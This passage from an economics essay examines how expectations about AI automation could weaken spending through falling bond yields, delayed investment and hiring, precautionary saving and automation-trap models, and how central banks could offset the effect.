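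On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't explain the whole drop.

To check whether this was luck, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they found that random dates would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side. With 30 days on either side, it was 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance. More than half the releases were in 2025, often within weeks of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

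Forecasts on Metaculus make the result more convincing. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 of the releases and later after the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. This pattern remained when Andrews and Farboodi accounted for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only the developer can run or rent out, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that closed models leave more of the gains with a few companies, while open ones spread them more widely. Because yields moved in opposite directions, the overall effect of AI news on them may be smaller than the closed releases suggest. But Andrews and Farboodi's results were similar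 when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

### Why good news might lower yields

If people simply expected AI to make everyone richer, yields should have risen. Investors might instead have lowered their growth forecasts, but it would be strange for them to do so each time AI turned out to be better than they had thought. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly 1.5 points, which is most of the growth rich countries normally expect.

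People might also have come to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely, which would give them more reason to save for an ordinary future. But for this alone to explain the fall in yields, each release would have to lower the perceived yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary bonds also rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, which a change in these odds alone wouldn't cause.

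In the reading closest to Shiller's worry, workers and other cautious savers expect to lose out, as in Maresca's newer model, and buy safe assets to protect themselves. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, also suggests that concentrated gains and an uncertain transition may make people more cautious. In Donaldson, Kim and Mehra's model, from *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, less stable wages make workers want more safe assets, and greater inequality makes shareholders want more too because their spending becomes more volatile.

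Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty about consumption explained very little of the fall in yields. Their calculation treats the whole country as one person, so it leaves out a programmer's fear for her own job if somebody else stands to gain what she loses. The result is therefore weak evidence against precautionary saving. A better objection is that neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases. If AI news were making shareholders richer at workers' expense, one would expect at least Nvidia's shares to rise.

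Rich owners may also be saving their gains. Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom in which capital gains go mostly to households that save more as they get wealthier. Their savings lower interest rates, and low rates help keep share prices and investment in AI high. As in the 60/40 example, owners don't spend much of their gains, but total spending can hold up because investment makes up the difference. Something similar may have been happening for decades. Rachel (2025) estimates in *What Next for r\*?* that the natural interest rate in advanced economies fell by about 5 percentage points over half a century, mostly because of changes in the supply of savings and other capital.

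The fall in yields may also have nothing to do with household spending. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that AI makes US government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that ten-year yields could fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully took this into account. Yields fell by only 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases, so even a small improvement in the outlook would be enough to explain it.

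The evidence on this is mixed. The cost of insuring against a US government default should fall if the government's debt becomes safer, but it showed no clear pattern around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell after good AI news, which a change in the government's finances wouldn't obviously explain. Congress might also use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as Kung and colleagues acknowledge it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

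None of these explanations fits the data well enough to rule out the others, and they have very different implications for spending. If frightened workers are buying bonds, consumption is probably weaker than it would otherwise be. If the government's debt has become safer, lower yields are good news because they make mortgages cheaper.

The falls in yields around releases are also small compared with the other forces that move interest rates. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, they would have lowered yields by 3 points in total, yet Rachel reports that real rates in financial markets have recently risen sharply. According to Horwich, data-centre construction is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment has offset this for now. A Reuters column reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a trade group for financial firms,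 both expect AI to raise the neutral real rate. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warns that a boom everyone expects can cause inflation.

In the 60/40 example, rates rise if owners spend enough of their expected gains and fall otherwise. The general rise in real rates therefore fits strong demand better than weak demand. But much of the demand comes from companies building data centres, and their spending could be hiding weaker spending by households.

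## Whether firms invest, wait or stop hiring

The same news about AI that the programmer reads might lead her employer to order more servers, put off opening a new office, or not replace the next person who leaves. If firms as a group spend more, they can make up for cautious households, but if they also hold back, the shortfall in spending grows.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a software company is thinking of spending $10 million on an office for 100 more programmers. It couldn't resell the office to anybody. The office would earn $1.5 million in its first year, and by the end of that year the company will know whether AI has made the extra programmers unnecessary. There is an even chance that the office will then be worth $20 million in future profits or nothing at all. Ignoring interest, the company can expect to gain, in millions of dollars:

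Build now: 1.5 + 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 1.5

Wait a year: 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5

Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is better. By waiting, the company gives up $1.5 million of profit but avoids a 50% chance of wasting $10 million. If it knew the office would be worth exactly $10 million after the first year, the same as the average, it would gain $1.5 million by building now and nothing by waiting. Uncertainty can therefore delay an investment even when the expected profit hasn't changed. Economists call the chance to wait a real option, and it is worth most when a firm can't get its money back.

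The same uncertainty that delays an office can speed up investment in a data centre when firms are racing for the same market. Suppose the $10 million would buy specialised equipment for a new AI service, with the same possible profits, but a rival might take the whole market while the company waits. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth $5 million × (1 − p), which is less than the $1.5 million expected from building now once p is above 70 per cent. The company then builds immediately, even though it still has a one-in-two chance of losing most of its money. Bivens, in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, attributes much AI investment to this kind of race to lead the market.

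In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) looked for the overall effect in American data from January 2016 to April 2025. He built a monthly index from newspaper articles that mentioned AI, the economy and uncertainty together. When the index jumped, share prices rose by about 0.6 per cent, probably because the events that raised it, such as the release of a new model, were also good news about productivity.

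To separate the two, Reyes removed the part of the index that followed the amount of news about AI and the economy. The remaining part measured when coverage was unusually focused on uncertainty. After a typical rise in this measure, share prices fell by 1.1 per cent, and hours worked and industrial production each fell by about 0.2 per cent. Hours recovered within about ten months. Wages fell by 0.1 per cent at first and were still nearly 0.2 per cent lower three years later, while employment hardly changed.

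These results support the idea that uncertainty about AI slows the economy, but the effect on output is small and short-lived. The measure also relies on very little information, because the amount of AI news explains 99 per cent of the movement in the original index. Reyes didn't include investment, so his study doesn't show whether firms were putting off new offices.

### What AI investment adds after imports

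Firms as a group were investing rather than waiting in 2026. American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent between July and September, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent, and in software at 9.6 per cent.

Much of that equipment came from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that imports of computers, parts and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added.

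The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth, which had been revised to an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. The headline's claim that these imports lowered growth is misleading, because the subtraction mostly cancels equipment that statisticians have already counted as investment. The third quarter may also not be typical, because some firms imported equipment early to avoid a tariff due in December.

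Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American builders, but some of those builders would otherwise have worked on something else. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that construction of other business buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and that firms in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, though Wiseman attributes this to high mortgage rates.

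For the third premise, this means that AI investment was offsetting much less missing household spending than a growth rate of 37 per cent suggests. It could offset more in a weak economy, because an electrician who wires a data centre would be more likely to have been out of work otherwise.

### How much shareholders were spending

Shareholders' spending may have mattered more than investment. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter. According to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026), household wealth was supporting this spending and the saving rate was still falling.

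In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a post for the Banque de France, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimated that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 per cent growth in American consumption in 2025, a contribution equal to roughly 0.7 per cent of GDP. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), put the contribution of wealth to American growth that year at only 0.1 percentage points. INSEE looked at the effects of AI in particular, while Bigot and Espic counted all household wealth, which may explain part of the gap. Bigot and Espic assumed that people respond to wealth as they did between 1990 and 2019.

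Economists disagree about how much a rise in share wealth increases spending. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, uses the conventional estimate that people spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. He reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks the figure has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic. Furman's reason is that consumption isn't an unusually large part of GDP, despite the huge rise in share prices. Ma (2025), in Fortune, covers an estimate of 5 cents.

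Estimates differ on whether consumption has become more responsive to share prices. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites an estimate that households' spending from each extra dollar of share wealth fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019, as wealth became more concentrated. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) found that total consumption had become more sensitive to share prices. Both could be true, because people can spend less of each dollar they gain while owning many more shares. Shares now make up about 31 per cent of American households' net worth, up from 26 per cent in 2000.

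### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

In the first week of November 2026, American shares lost about $3 trillion in value. The table shows how much this loss would eventually reduce consumer spending, which was running at $22.5 trillion a year. It also shows the effect of a crash that Baker considers, in which shares fall by 30 per cent, or $24 trillion.

| Spending per dollar of share wealth | After a $3 trillion loss | After a $24 trillion loss |
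|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | −$30 billion (0.1%) | −$240 billion (1.1%) |
| 3 cents | −$90 billion (0.4%) | −$720 billion (3.2%) |
| 5 cents | −$150 billion (0.7%) | −$1.2 trillion (5.3%) |

On any of these estimates, the November loss is too small to cause a recession by reducing shareholders' spending. A 30 per cent crash could do much more damage, and Baker thinks it would almost certainly cause a recession if AI investment collapsed too. His figure of $24 trillion is probably too high for American households, since foreigners own some of the shares. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) adds that imports would fall along with investment, which would limit the damage to GDP. It concludes that if share prices failed to recover from the November fall, growth would slow but stay positive, although a disorderly fall could frighten people into cutting back further.

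Household spending had already weakened before the November fall. Adjusted for inflation, it was flat in both September and October, according to Marketplace's *Why consumers are being more patient and putting off purchases* (2026). In October, sales fell for the kinds of purchases that nervous people find easiest to postpone, by 1.6 per cent at car and parts dealers and by 2.3 per cent at furniture stores, according to D'Innocenzio's *Shoppers slowed spending in October as high prices lead to caution* (2026).

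Consumer spending was weak in October even though income after tax and inflation rose by 0.5 per cent, according to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Stalls In October as Inflation Eats Into Gains* (2026), so households probably saved more. Fear of AI might have contributed, but D'Innocenzio blames high prices and general economic uncertainty. Households might also have only been catching up on saving after two months of disappointing incomes. The official spending figures published by the end of November stop at October, so they don't cover how households responded to the fall in share prices.

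The effect of a fall in share prices on spending depends on its cause as well as its size. If investors doubt that AI will make money, shares in chipmakers and AI developers should fall the most, and shares in companies that AI might have replaced should do better than others. The programmer's pension fund would lose value, but she would have less reason to worry about her job and might buy the car after all. If investors instead expect AI to replace workers sooner, shares in chipmakers might rise while shares in staffing agencies and consumer businesses fall, and she would have more reason to save.

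Econbrowser says the boom could end because of trouble financing AI investment or a change in government policy. Either would make investors expect AI to earn less without making them expect faster automation. A recession that started this way would be the kind of AI bust described earlier.

A downturn caused by investors' doubts about AI could still lead companies to automate more jobs, such as programming. In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics says that companies have "barely begun" to adjust their workforces to AI, and that they tend to restructure during downturns.

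### Leaving jobs empty

Hiring someone is also an investment that a firm can't fully undo, because it has to recruit and train her and may have to pay severance if it lets her go. If the firm thinks AI might be able to do the job a year from now, it can wait and ask the rest of the team to cover the work. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 150 of them leave each year. If it replaces only half of them, it will have 925 employees after a year without dismissing anybody.

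Leaving one job unfilled can reduce spending more than several workers' fear of losing theirs. A graduate who would have taken home $50,000 might spend $30,000 less while she lives with her parents and keeps looking for work. Ten programmers who each cut their spending by $2,800, as in the earlier example, would spend $28,000 less in total. The graduate has actually lost income, but this is still an anticipation effect because the company didn't hire her based on what it expected AI to do. The company's owners gain the salary it saves and may spend some of it.

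There is no good measure of how many firms are holding back on hiring because they expect to use AI later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Ahn and Carollo both found weaker hiring, which might be a sign of this, but hiring would also fall if AI were already doing the work. A better test would take firms that expect to use AI but have not yet bought any, and compare the share of vacancies they fill with the share filled by otherwise similar firms.

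The general hiring figures for 2026 are also inconclusive. Oxford Economics found that small firms accounted for a shrinking share of new jobs, according to Pringle, but the payroll company ADP counted more new jobs at small firms than at large ones in October. Unemployment was steady at around 4 per cent.

Companies also have a reason to delay layoffs, because experienced staff may be hard to replace if AI disappoints. Reyes gives a similar explanation for why employment hardly changed in his study. In his account, firms don't yet know which employees they will need to make AI work, so they keep their staff and cut hours and pay instead.

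To explain the fall in pay, Reyes cites the economists Leduc and Liu and suggests that uncertainty about AI weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose the programmer's work is worth $120,000 a year to her employer, she could earn $80,000 elsewhere, and the two split the difference, so she earns $100,000. If news about AI convinces her that she could get only $70,000 elsewhere, the same split gives her $95,000. Her pay also falls if she could still earn $80,000 elsewhere but her employer could make $10,000 a year by replacing her with AI. The employer would then pay her at most $110,000, and the midpoint between that and $80,000 is again $95,000.

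Either way, she has lost $5,000 a year without any automation. That gives her a reason to spend less even if she isn't worried about the future. But her employer has gained the same amount, and lower wages make hiring more profitable, so weaker bargaining power doesn't have to reduce total spending or employment. Reyes offers weaker bargaining power only as one possible explanation, and his data don't test it directly.

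### Why firms might automate too much even if they can see the danger

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Falk and Tsoukalas, uses a model to explain why firms might automate even if they can see that it will leave them with fewer customers.

Suppose an industry has N identical firms that pay each worker $100,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's job for $30,000. A firm saves $70,000 for each job it automates, but it also has to pay to integrate AI. Each job is harder to automate than the one before, so suppose this cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100,000 for the last.

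Displaced workers replace 30 per cent of their lost $100,000 income through new jobs or benefits, so each loses $70,000. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35,000 in sales for every job it automates. The firm that automated the job loses only its share of that, $35,000/N, where N is the number of firms. With seven firms, it loses $5,000 and its rivals lose the other $30,000.

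Each firm keeps automating until the next job would cost as much to integrate as the firm would gain from automating it. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $35,000. The share of jobs they automate is:

Acting separately: (70,000 − 35,000/N) / 100,000

Acting together: (70,000 − 35,000) / 100,000 = 35%

Two firms acting separately automate 52.5 per cent of jobs, and seven firms automate 65 per cent. With very many firms, each ignores almost all of the lost sales, and they automate 70 per cent, twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. The table shows how this affects their profits, averaged over all the jobs the industry started with.

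| Per original job | 35% automated | 70% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on wages, after paying for AI | $24,500 | $49,000 |
| Lost sales | $12,250 | $24,500 |
| Cost of integrating AI | $6,125 | $24,500 |
| Change in profit | +$6,125 | $0 |
| Change in workers' income | −$24,500 | −$49,000 |

At 70 per cent, the firms' profits have fallen back to their level before automation, and their workers have lost twice as much income as they would have at 35 per cent.

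Firms that foresee the fall in sales will still automate, because that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. If they all hold back, it can save $70,000 by automating the next job and lose almost nothing in sales. If they all automate, its sales fall anyway and it needs the savings. A promise to hold back would not last, since every firm would gain by breaking it.

This model is a useful answer to the claim that sensible firms would stop before they ruined their own market, but its assumptions make it less informative about recessions.

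**Output never falls in the model.** Firms always make and sell the same amount, and weaker demand only lowers the price, so customers who still have jobs can buy more with their pay. Workers lose their jobs because AI replaces them, so the model doesn't describe a slump in which factories stand idle.

**The model has only one industry.** Workers might spend half of their income on a very large part of the economy, but few spend half on insurance or software. If workers spent only 5 per cent of their income on the industry's products, the jointly best rate would be 66.5 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that firms choose. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because displaced workers also buy less from every other industry. They are right about the economy as a whole, but then an agreement within one industry would not be enough to fix the problem.

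The model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension where they spend half there, seven firms automate about 61 per cent of jobs instead of 65, so excess automation shrinks only a little. The model also treats the money spent on AI and on integrating it as lost to the industry, although in reality some of it pays engineers and builders who are customers too.

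**The model has no central bank.** Lower interest rates could restore the industry's sales, but they would not change the 70 per cent, because the firm's calculation doesn't include the general level of demand. A central bank could therefore fix too little spending in this model without fixing too much automation.

Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, but that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to cause this. Their model has only one period, so it leaves out people saving because of what might happen later.

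### When firms automate because they expect others to

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same link between one firm's wages and another firm's sales, but in its model expectations can determine the outcome. It describes a town's law firms, accountants and design studios, all of which already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists or let AI do much of the team's work. Specialists improve the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales, but it has to pay them even when business is slow. An automated firm has a smaller payroll but pays more in AI fees for each dollar of sales.

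Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees and has a payroll of $2 million. An automated firm keeps 60 cents and has a payroll of $1 million. The team is worth keeping if sales are more than $5 million, because the extra 20 cents on each dollar then adds up to more than the extra $1 million of payroll.

Each firm's sales depend on what the other firms do. Suppose clients from outside the town spend $2 million at each firm, residents own all the firms and spend five-sixths of their income on local services, and the AI fees leave the town. Each firm then has sales of $6 million if every firm keeps its team and $4 million if every firm automates.

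| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $6 million | $2.8 million | $2.6 million |
| Automate | $4 million | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |

A firm does best to match the others, keeping its team if they keep theirs and automating if they automate. Either outcome can therefore last, even though every firm earns twice as much when they all keep their teams.

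Firms in the full model reorganise at different times, so each must guess how strong local business will be until it can reorganise again. From the same starting point, firms automate if they expect sales to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect sales to grow. This fits the phrase "self-fulfilling prophesy" better than Shiller's story does, because here the expectation of automation causes the automation. The model does not include frightened households, but if they saved enough to push sales below $5 million and firms expected sales to stay there, firms would start to automate.

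The two models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how rivals' decisions affect a firm's incentive to automate. In the Layoff Trap, automating the next job is equally profitable whatever other firms do, so more optimistic firms would automate just as much. In the Reverse Big Push, optimism can lead firms to keep their teams, at least when keeping teams and automating are both possible outcomes. If AI became good enough that a team no longer earned a firm more per dollar of sales than automation did, firms would automate regardless of their expectations.

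The Reverse Big Push is also a model of a town, which can't set its own interest rate and buys its AI from elsewhere. It suits a country that imports AI better than it suits the United States, where much of what a law firm pays for AI goes to another American company. That company may spend it on staff and data centres, or on chips from Taiwan. Banerjee and Wang's results are theoretical, and the two don't estimate how close any real town is to the point where its firms would start to automate.

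## From weaker spending to recession, and what central banks can do

Unlike Banerjee and Wang's town, the United States can lower its own interest rate when spending falls. Frightened households would therefore cause a US recession only if their first cut in spending were very large, or if the cut grew before the Federal Reserve (the Fed) could offset it.

Just over 10 per cent of workers told the Boston Fed that they were worried about losing their jobs to AI. Suppose 10 per cent of workers cut their spending by 5 per cent. If they normally spend about as much as everyone else, total consumption falls by 0.5 per cent. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so demand falls by about 0.3 per cent of GDP. An economy that would have grown by 2 per cent grows by about 1.7 per cent.

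The effect is larger if the worried workers are well paid. According to Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending, depending on the survey. If all the worried workers were in that fifth, they would make up half of it, and the same 5 per cent cut in their spending would reduce GDP by 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. But the worried workers in the Boston Fed's survey were only slightly better educated than the rest, so the reduction is probably closer to a third of a per cent.

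### How fear can confirm itself

When the programmer doesn't buy her car, the dealer earns less and spends less. This is the ordinary multiplier, which works through people who have lost income. Several economists have studied a second feedback, through people whose income hasn't fallen. The dealer stops hiring, and a mechanic at another garage notices that nobody is advertising jobs. He is still on full pay, but he starts saving in case he loses his job.

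Morten Ravn and Vincent Sterk built a model of this loop in *Job Uncertainty and Deep Recessions* (2017). Workers in the model can't fully insure themselves against unemployment, firms adjust prices slowly, and filling a vacancy takes time and money. When layoffs rise, people who still have jobs save more. Firms then sell less and advertise fewer vacancies, so anyone who loses a job takes longer to find another, which gives people with jobs more reason to save.

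For example, if the programmer takes home about $8,300 a month and would need two months to find new work, losing her job would cost her about $17,000 before any benefits. If hiring slows and she would need four months, it would cost her twice as much, even though her chance of losing the job hasn't changed. This part of the loop may already be happening in some AI-exposed occupations, where hiring has weakened more than layoffs have risen.

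In a later paper, *Macroeconomic Fluctuations with HANK & SAM* (2021), Ravn and Sterk showed that pessimism can be enough to start the loop. If everyone expects jobs to be scarce, they save more, so firms stop hiring and jobs become scarce. The economy can fall into a temporary period of weak demand and high unemployment even if its technology hasn't changed. This is the closest thing in economic theory to Shiller's claim. The paper shows that sensible people could bring about such an episode, but not that one is likely.

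In *Unemployment (Fears) and Deflationary Spirals* (2018), by Wouter den Haan, Pontus Rendahl and Markus Riegler, people who fear unemployment can put their extra savings into shares in firms, which pays for new jobs, or hold money, which doesn't. When more people want to hold money, they buy fewer goods and prices fall. Suppose a café pays a worker $20 an hour and sells coffee at $5, so an hour's wage equals the price of four coffees. If the price falls to $4.75 and the wage stays at $20, the wage equals the price of about 4.2 coffees. The café makes less profit, so its shares become less attractive and savers want to hold even more money.

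The result depends on dollar wages being slow to fall. If the café could cut the wage to $19, the worker would cost four coffees again, and more of the extra saving would go into firms and create jobs. In that version of the model, fear of unemployment makes recessions milder. So economists could agree about how frightened households are and still disagree about whether their saving destroys jobs or funds new ones.

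Fear of automation could also help bring about the automation people fear. Rosalsky reports research suggesting that past downturns sped up automation, and in Chen's model, firms with disappointing sales replace more workers with AI, which lowers sales further. New kinds of work for people counteract this spiral. Chen gives a formula for when the spiral becomes explosive, but the formula isn't reliable because the stability condition in the proof contradicts an equation in the same proof.

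### How large the feedback might be

In *Uncertainty Shocks Are Aggregate Demand Shocks* (2016), Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu used data to estimate the effect of uncertainty. For the United States, they counted the people in a survey who said it was a bad time to buy a car because the future was uncertain. The programmer would have been one of them. People answer the survey before most of that month's economic data come out, so Leduc and Liu could separate a rise in uncertainty from people's reactions to the latest figures.

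After uncertainty rose, unemployment went up and inflation went down. That combination points to weak demand, since a loss of productive capacity would normally push inflation up. American unemployment rose from about 5 to 10 per cent during the Great Recession and the slow recovery, and Leduc and Liu attributed at least one percentage point of that rise to uncertainty. This is an important contribution to a recession that began for other reasons. They found that uncertainty did little in the recession of 1981–82. One possible reason is that interest rates were far above zero in 1982 but close to zero in 2009.

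Ravn and Sterk, like den Haan and his colleagues, study model economies, so the size of any effect they report depends on their assumptions about wages, savings and insurance. Another way to get a rough idea of the effect's size is to combine the estimates of how people respond to the risk of losing their jobs.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that every 1 per cent fall in output makes people think their chance of losing their job within a year has risen by one percentage point. If all their spending responds as food spending did in Hendren's study, consumption falls by another 0.27 per cent, or 0.18 per cent of GDP. If they respond as strongly as the Norwegian engineers, it falls by about 0.6 per cent, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. Call this extra cut f, the first cut D and the ordinary multiplier k. The total fall in output is then:

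Fall in output = k × D / (1 − k × f)

The table starts from the third of a per cent above and uses a multiplier of 1.5, with no response from the central bank.

| How people respond to the extra risk | Extra cut for each 1% of output lost | Total fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| They do not respond | 0 | 0.5% |
| As in Hendren's study | 0.18% of GDP | 0.7% |
| Like the Norwegian engineers | 0.4% of GDP | 1.25% |

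The loss in the last row would more than halve 2 per cent growth but not cancel it. The loop dies out in all three cases because each round is smaller than the one before. If k × f reached 1, the rounds would no longer shrink. With the Norwegian response, that would happen if each 1 per cent of lost output raised people's perceived risk by about 1.7 points instead of one. That number isn't absurd, so whether a much deeper slump is possible depends on things nobody has measured well, above all how quickly people start to fear for their own jobs when they hear about other people's layoffs.

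Three things make an endless spiral less likely than the formula suggests. Households stop cutting back once they have built up the savings they want. Unemployment benefits reduce how much they need to save. And the formula leaves out the central bank, which can make borrowing cheaper at any point.

### A slump after automation arrives

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a shift of income from workers to owners of capital can cause a slump even if no one is afraid. Working through the numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the central bank. The same equations also show what happens when people hear about the automation in advance.

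Start with output of 100, of which owners receive 40 and workers 60. Let J be capital's share of income and Y be output. Output has to equal total spending, so:

Y = (1 − J) × Y + owners' consumption + investment

The first term is workers' spending, because they spend all they earn. Moving it to the left gives:

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment

Owners' income is J × Y, which is 40 here. If investment and the real interest rate don't change, owners' consumption depends only on their wealth, which depends only on the income their capital earns, again J × Y. J doesn't appear anywhere else in the equation, so owners' income stays at 40 when automation changes J. If automation raises J, capital's share of output, from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls from 100 to 40/0.43, or about 93, a drop of 7 per cent.

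Workers' income falls by nearly 12 per cent, from 60 to 53. The owners get a larger share of a smaller economy, and their income stays the same. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". It has the same cause as the Layoff Trap, which is that each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose.

The fall in output is the same if firms can change their investment freely. Automation makes firms want more machines, but weak sales make them want fewer, and the two effects cancel in this model. With the other values that Fornaro and Wolf chose, employment would end up about 13 per cent lower.

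### The same technology with full employment

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone in work, the same automation eventually raises output by 10 per cent. Firms invest heavily at first because they need more equipment to use the new technology. Workers are still worse off for a while, because their share of income falls before output rises much, but in the end they consume more than they did at the start.

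A fairly small difference in interest rates separates this boom from the slump. The real return on capital in the model starts at 5.5 per cent. Solving the equations with Fornaro and Wolf's values shows that it has to settle at about 4.7 per cent to keep everyone employed. If the central bank held it at 5.5 per cent, 0.8 points too high, output would be 7 per cent lower than at the start instead of 10 per cent higher.

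The 7 per cent figure is based on the assumptions that the central bank never responds to rising unemployment and that spending is extremely sensitive to a permanent change in interest rates. Those assumptions are a good reason not to treat it as a forecast, and Fornaro and Wolf don't offer it as one. They describe their numbers as an illustration and say that AI could raise demand if people expected it to speed up growth.

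Keeping everyone employed also causes inflation at first. In the first year of the example, capital's share rises from 40 to 41.5 per cent, but output rises by only about 0.4 per cent because firms haven't yet built the new equipment. Firms will keep all their workers only if pay buys about 2 per cent less. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise by about 2 per cent instead. A central bank that refused to allow this would have to accept higher unemployment. Later, as workers get more equipment and become more productive, inflation falls slightly below the central bank's target.

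The natural interest rate also rises during the investment boom, then drops below its starting level because workers receive a smaller share of income and consume less. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, safe bonds initially pay 0.5 per cent after inflation. The example's values imply that the natural rate on these bonds eventually falls to about −0.4 per cent. If the central bank can't lower the rate below zero, it can't keep everyone employed, and output settles only about 2 per cent above its starting level instead of 10 per cent.

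For simplicity, Fornaro and Wolf place this floor at a *real* interest rate of zero, but actual central banks face a floor on the nominal rate, which is the rate before subtracting inflation. If inflation is 2 per cent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 per cent, so a central bank can match a natural rate of −0.4 per cent. Their trap would need either a larger fall in the natural rate or inflation close to zero.

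### Why nothing happens beforehand in this model

Fornaro and Wolf don't examine what would happen if people heard about automation five years before it arrived, but the answer follows clearly from their equations.

Suppose the central bank holds the real interest rate, r, fixed and firms can change investment without extra costs. Each year, firms choose how much capital, K, to have ready for the next year:

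K(next year) = J × Y (next year) / (r + δ)

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Investment is next year's capital minus what is left of this year's. Owners choose how much to consume based on the interest rate, their wealth and what they expect to consume later. Workers spend what they earn this year, regardless of news about the future.

Capital's share therefore affects firms' and owners' decisions only through J × Y, the income that capital earns. If J × Y stays at 40 every year, capital, investment and owners' consumption also stay constant, and every equation holds whether or not people know how the share will change. Output each year is then 40 divided by that year's capital share.

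| | Capital's share | Owners' income | Workers' income | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five years after the news | 40% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Once automation arrives | 43% | 40 | 53 | 93 |

In this model, the news has no effect on output until the automation arrives. Owners expect a larger share of a smaller economy, which leaves their income the same, so they have no reason to change their spending. Firms expect capital to earn the same return, so they keep investing as before. Workers have reason to worry, but they don't save, so they can't respond by saving more. Adding a cost to changing investment doesn't alter the result, because that cost depends on capital and investment, which stay the same.

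If people instead expected the central bank to keep everyone employed after automation arrived, they would expect capital to earn more. Firms would order equipment early to have it ready in time, and demand before automation arrived would be too strong rather than too weak.

Anticipation can therefore cause a slump only if some workers save. Suppose people who can save account for half of workers' spending, or 30 of the 60. Suppose also that they have 20 years of work left, like the programmer, and are certain that their pay will fall by 12 per cent from the sixth year. Their expected lifetime pay falls by almost 9 per cent, and they spread the loss over their lives, so they spend about 2.6 less today. The other workers spend whatever they earn, so they cut back as their incomes fall, and output drops by about 3.7 per cent before any job has been automated. If the savers think there is only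 a one-in-four chance of the pay cut, output drops by about 0.9 per cent.

These figures are rough, and they leave out precautionary saving, which would make the drop larger. They also assume that people expect the central bank to do nothing for decades. If workers believed it would prevent the later slump, they would have less reason to save now. A central bank can therefore reduce an anticipatory slump partly by convincing people that it will prevent the later one, even before it changes interest rates.

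### Interest rates in late 2026

The Fed was raising interest rates in late 2026 because it thought spending and prices were growing too fast. In September it had raised them for the first time in three years. Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, reports that the vote was unanimous and that the Fed signalled no cuts through 2027. The main rate was then between 3.75 and 4 per cent, or about 3.9 per cent in practice.

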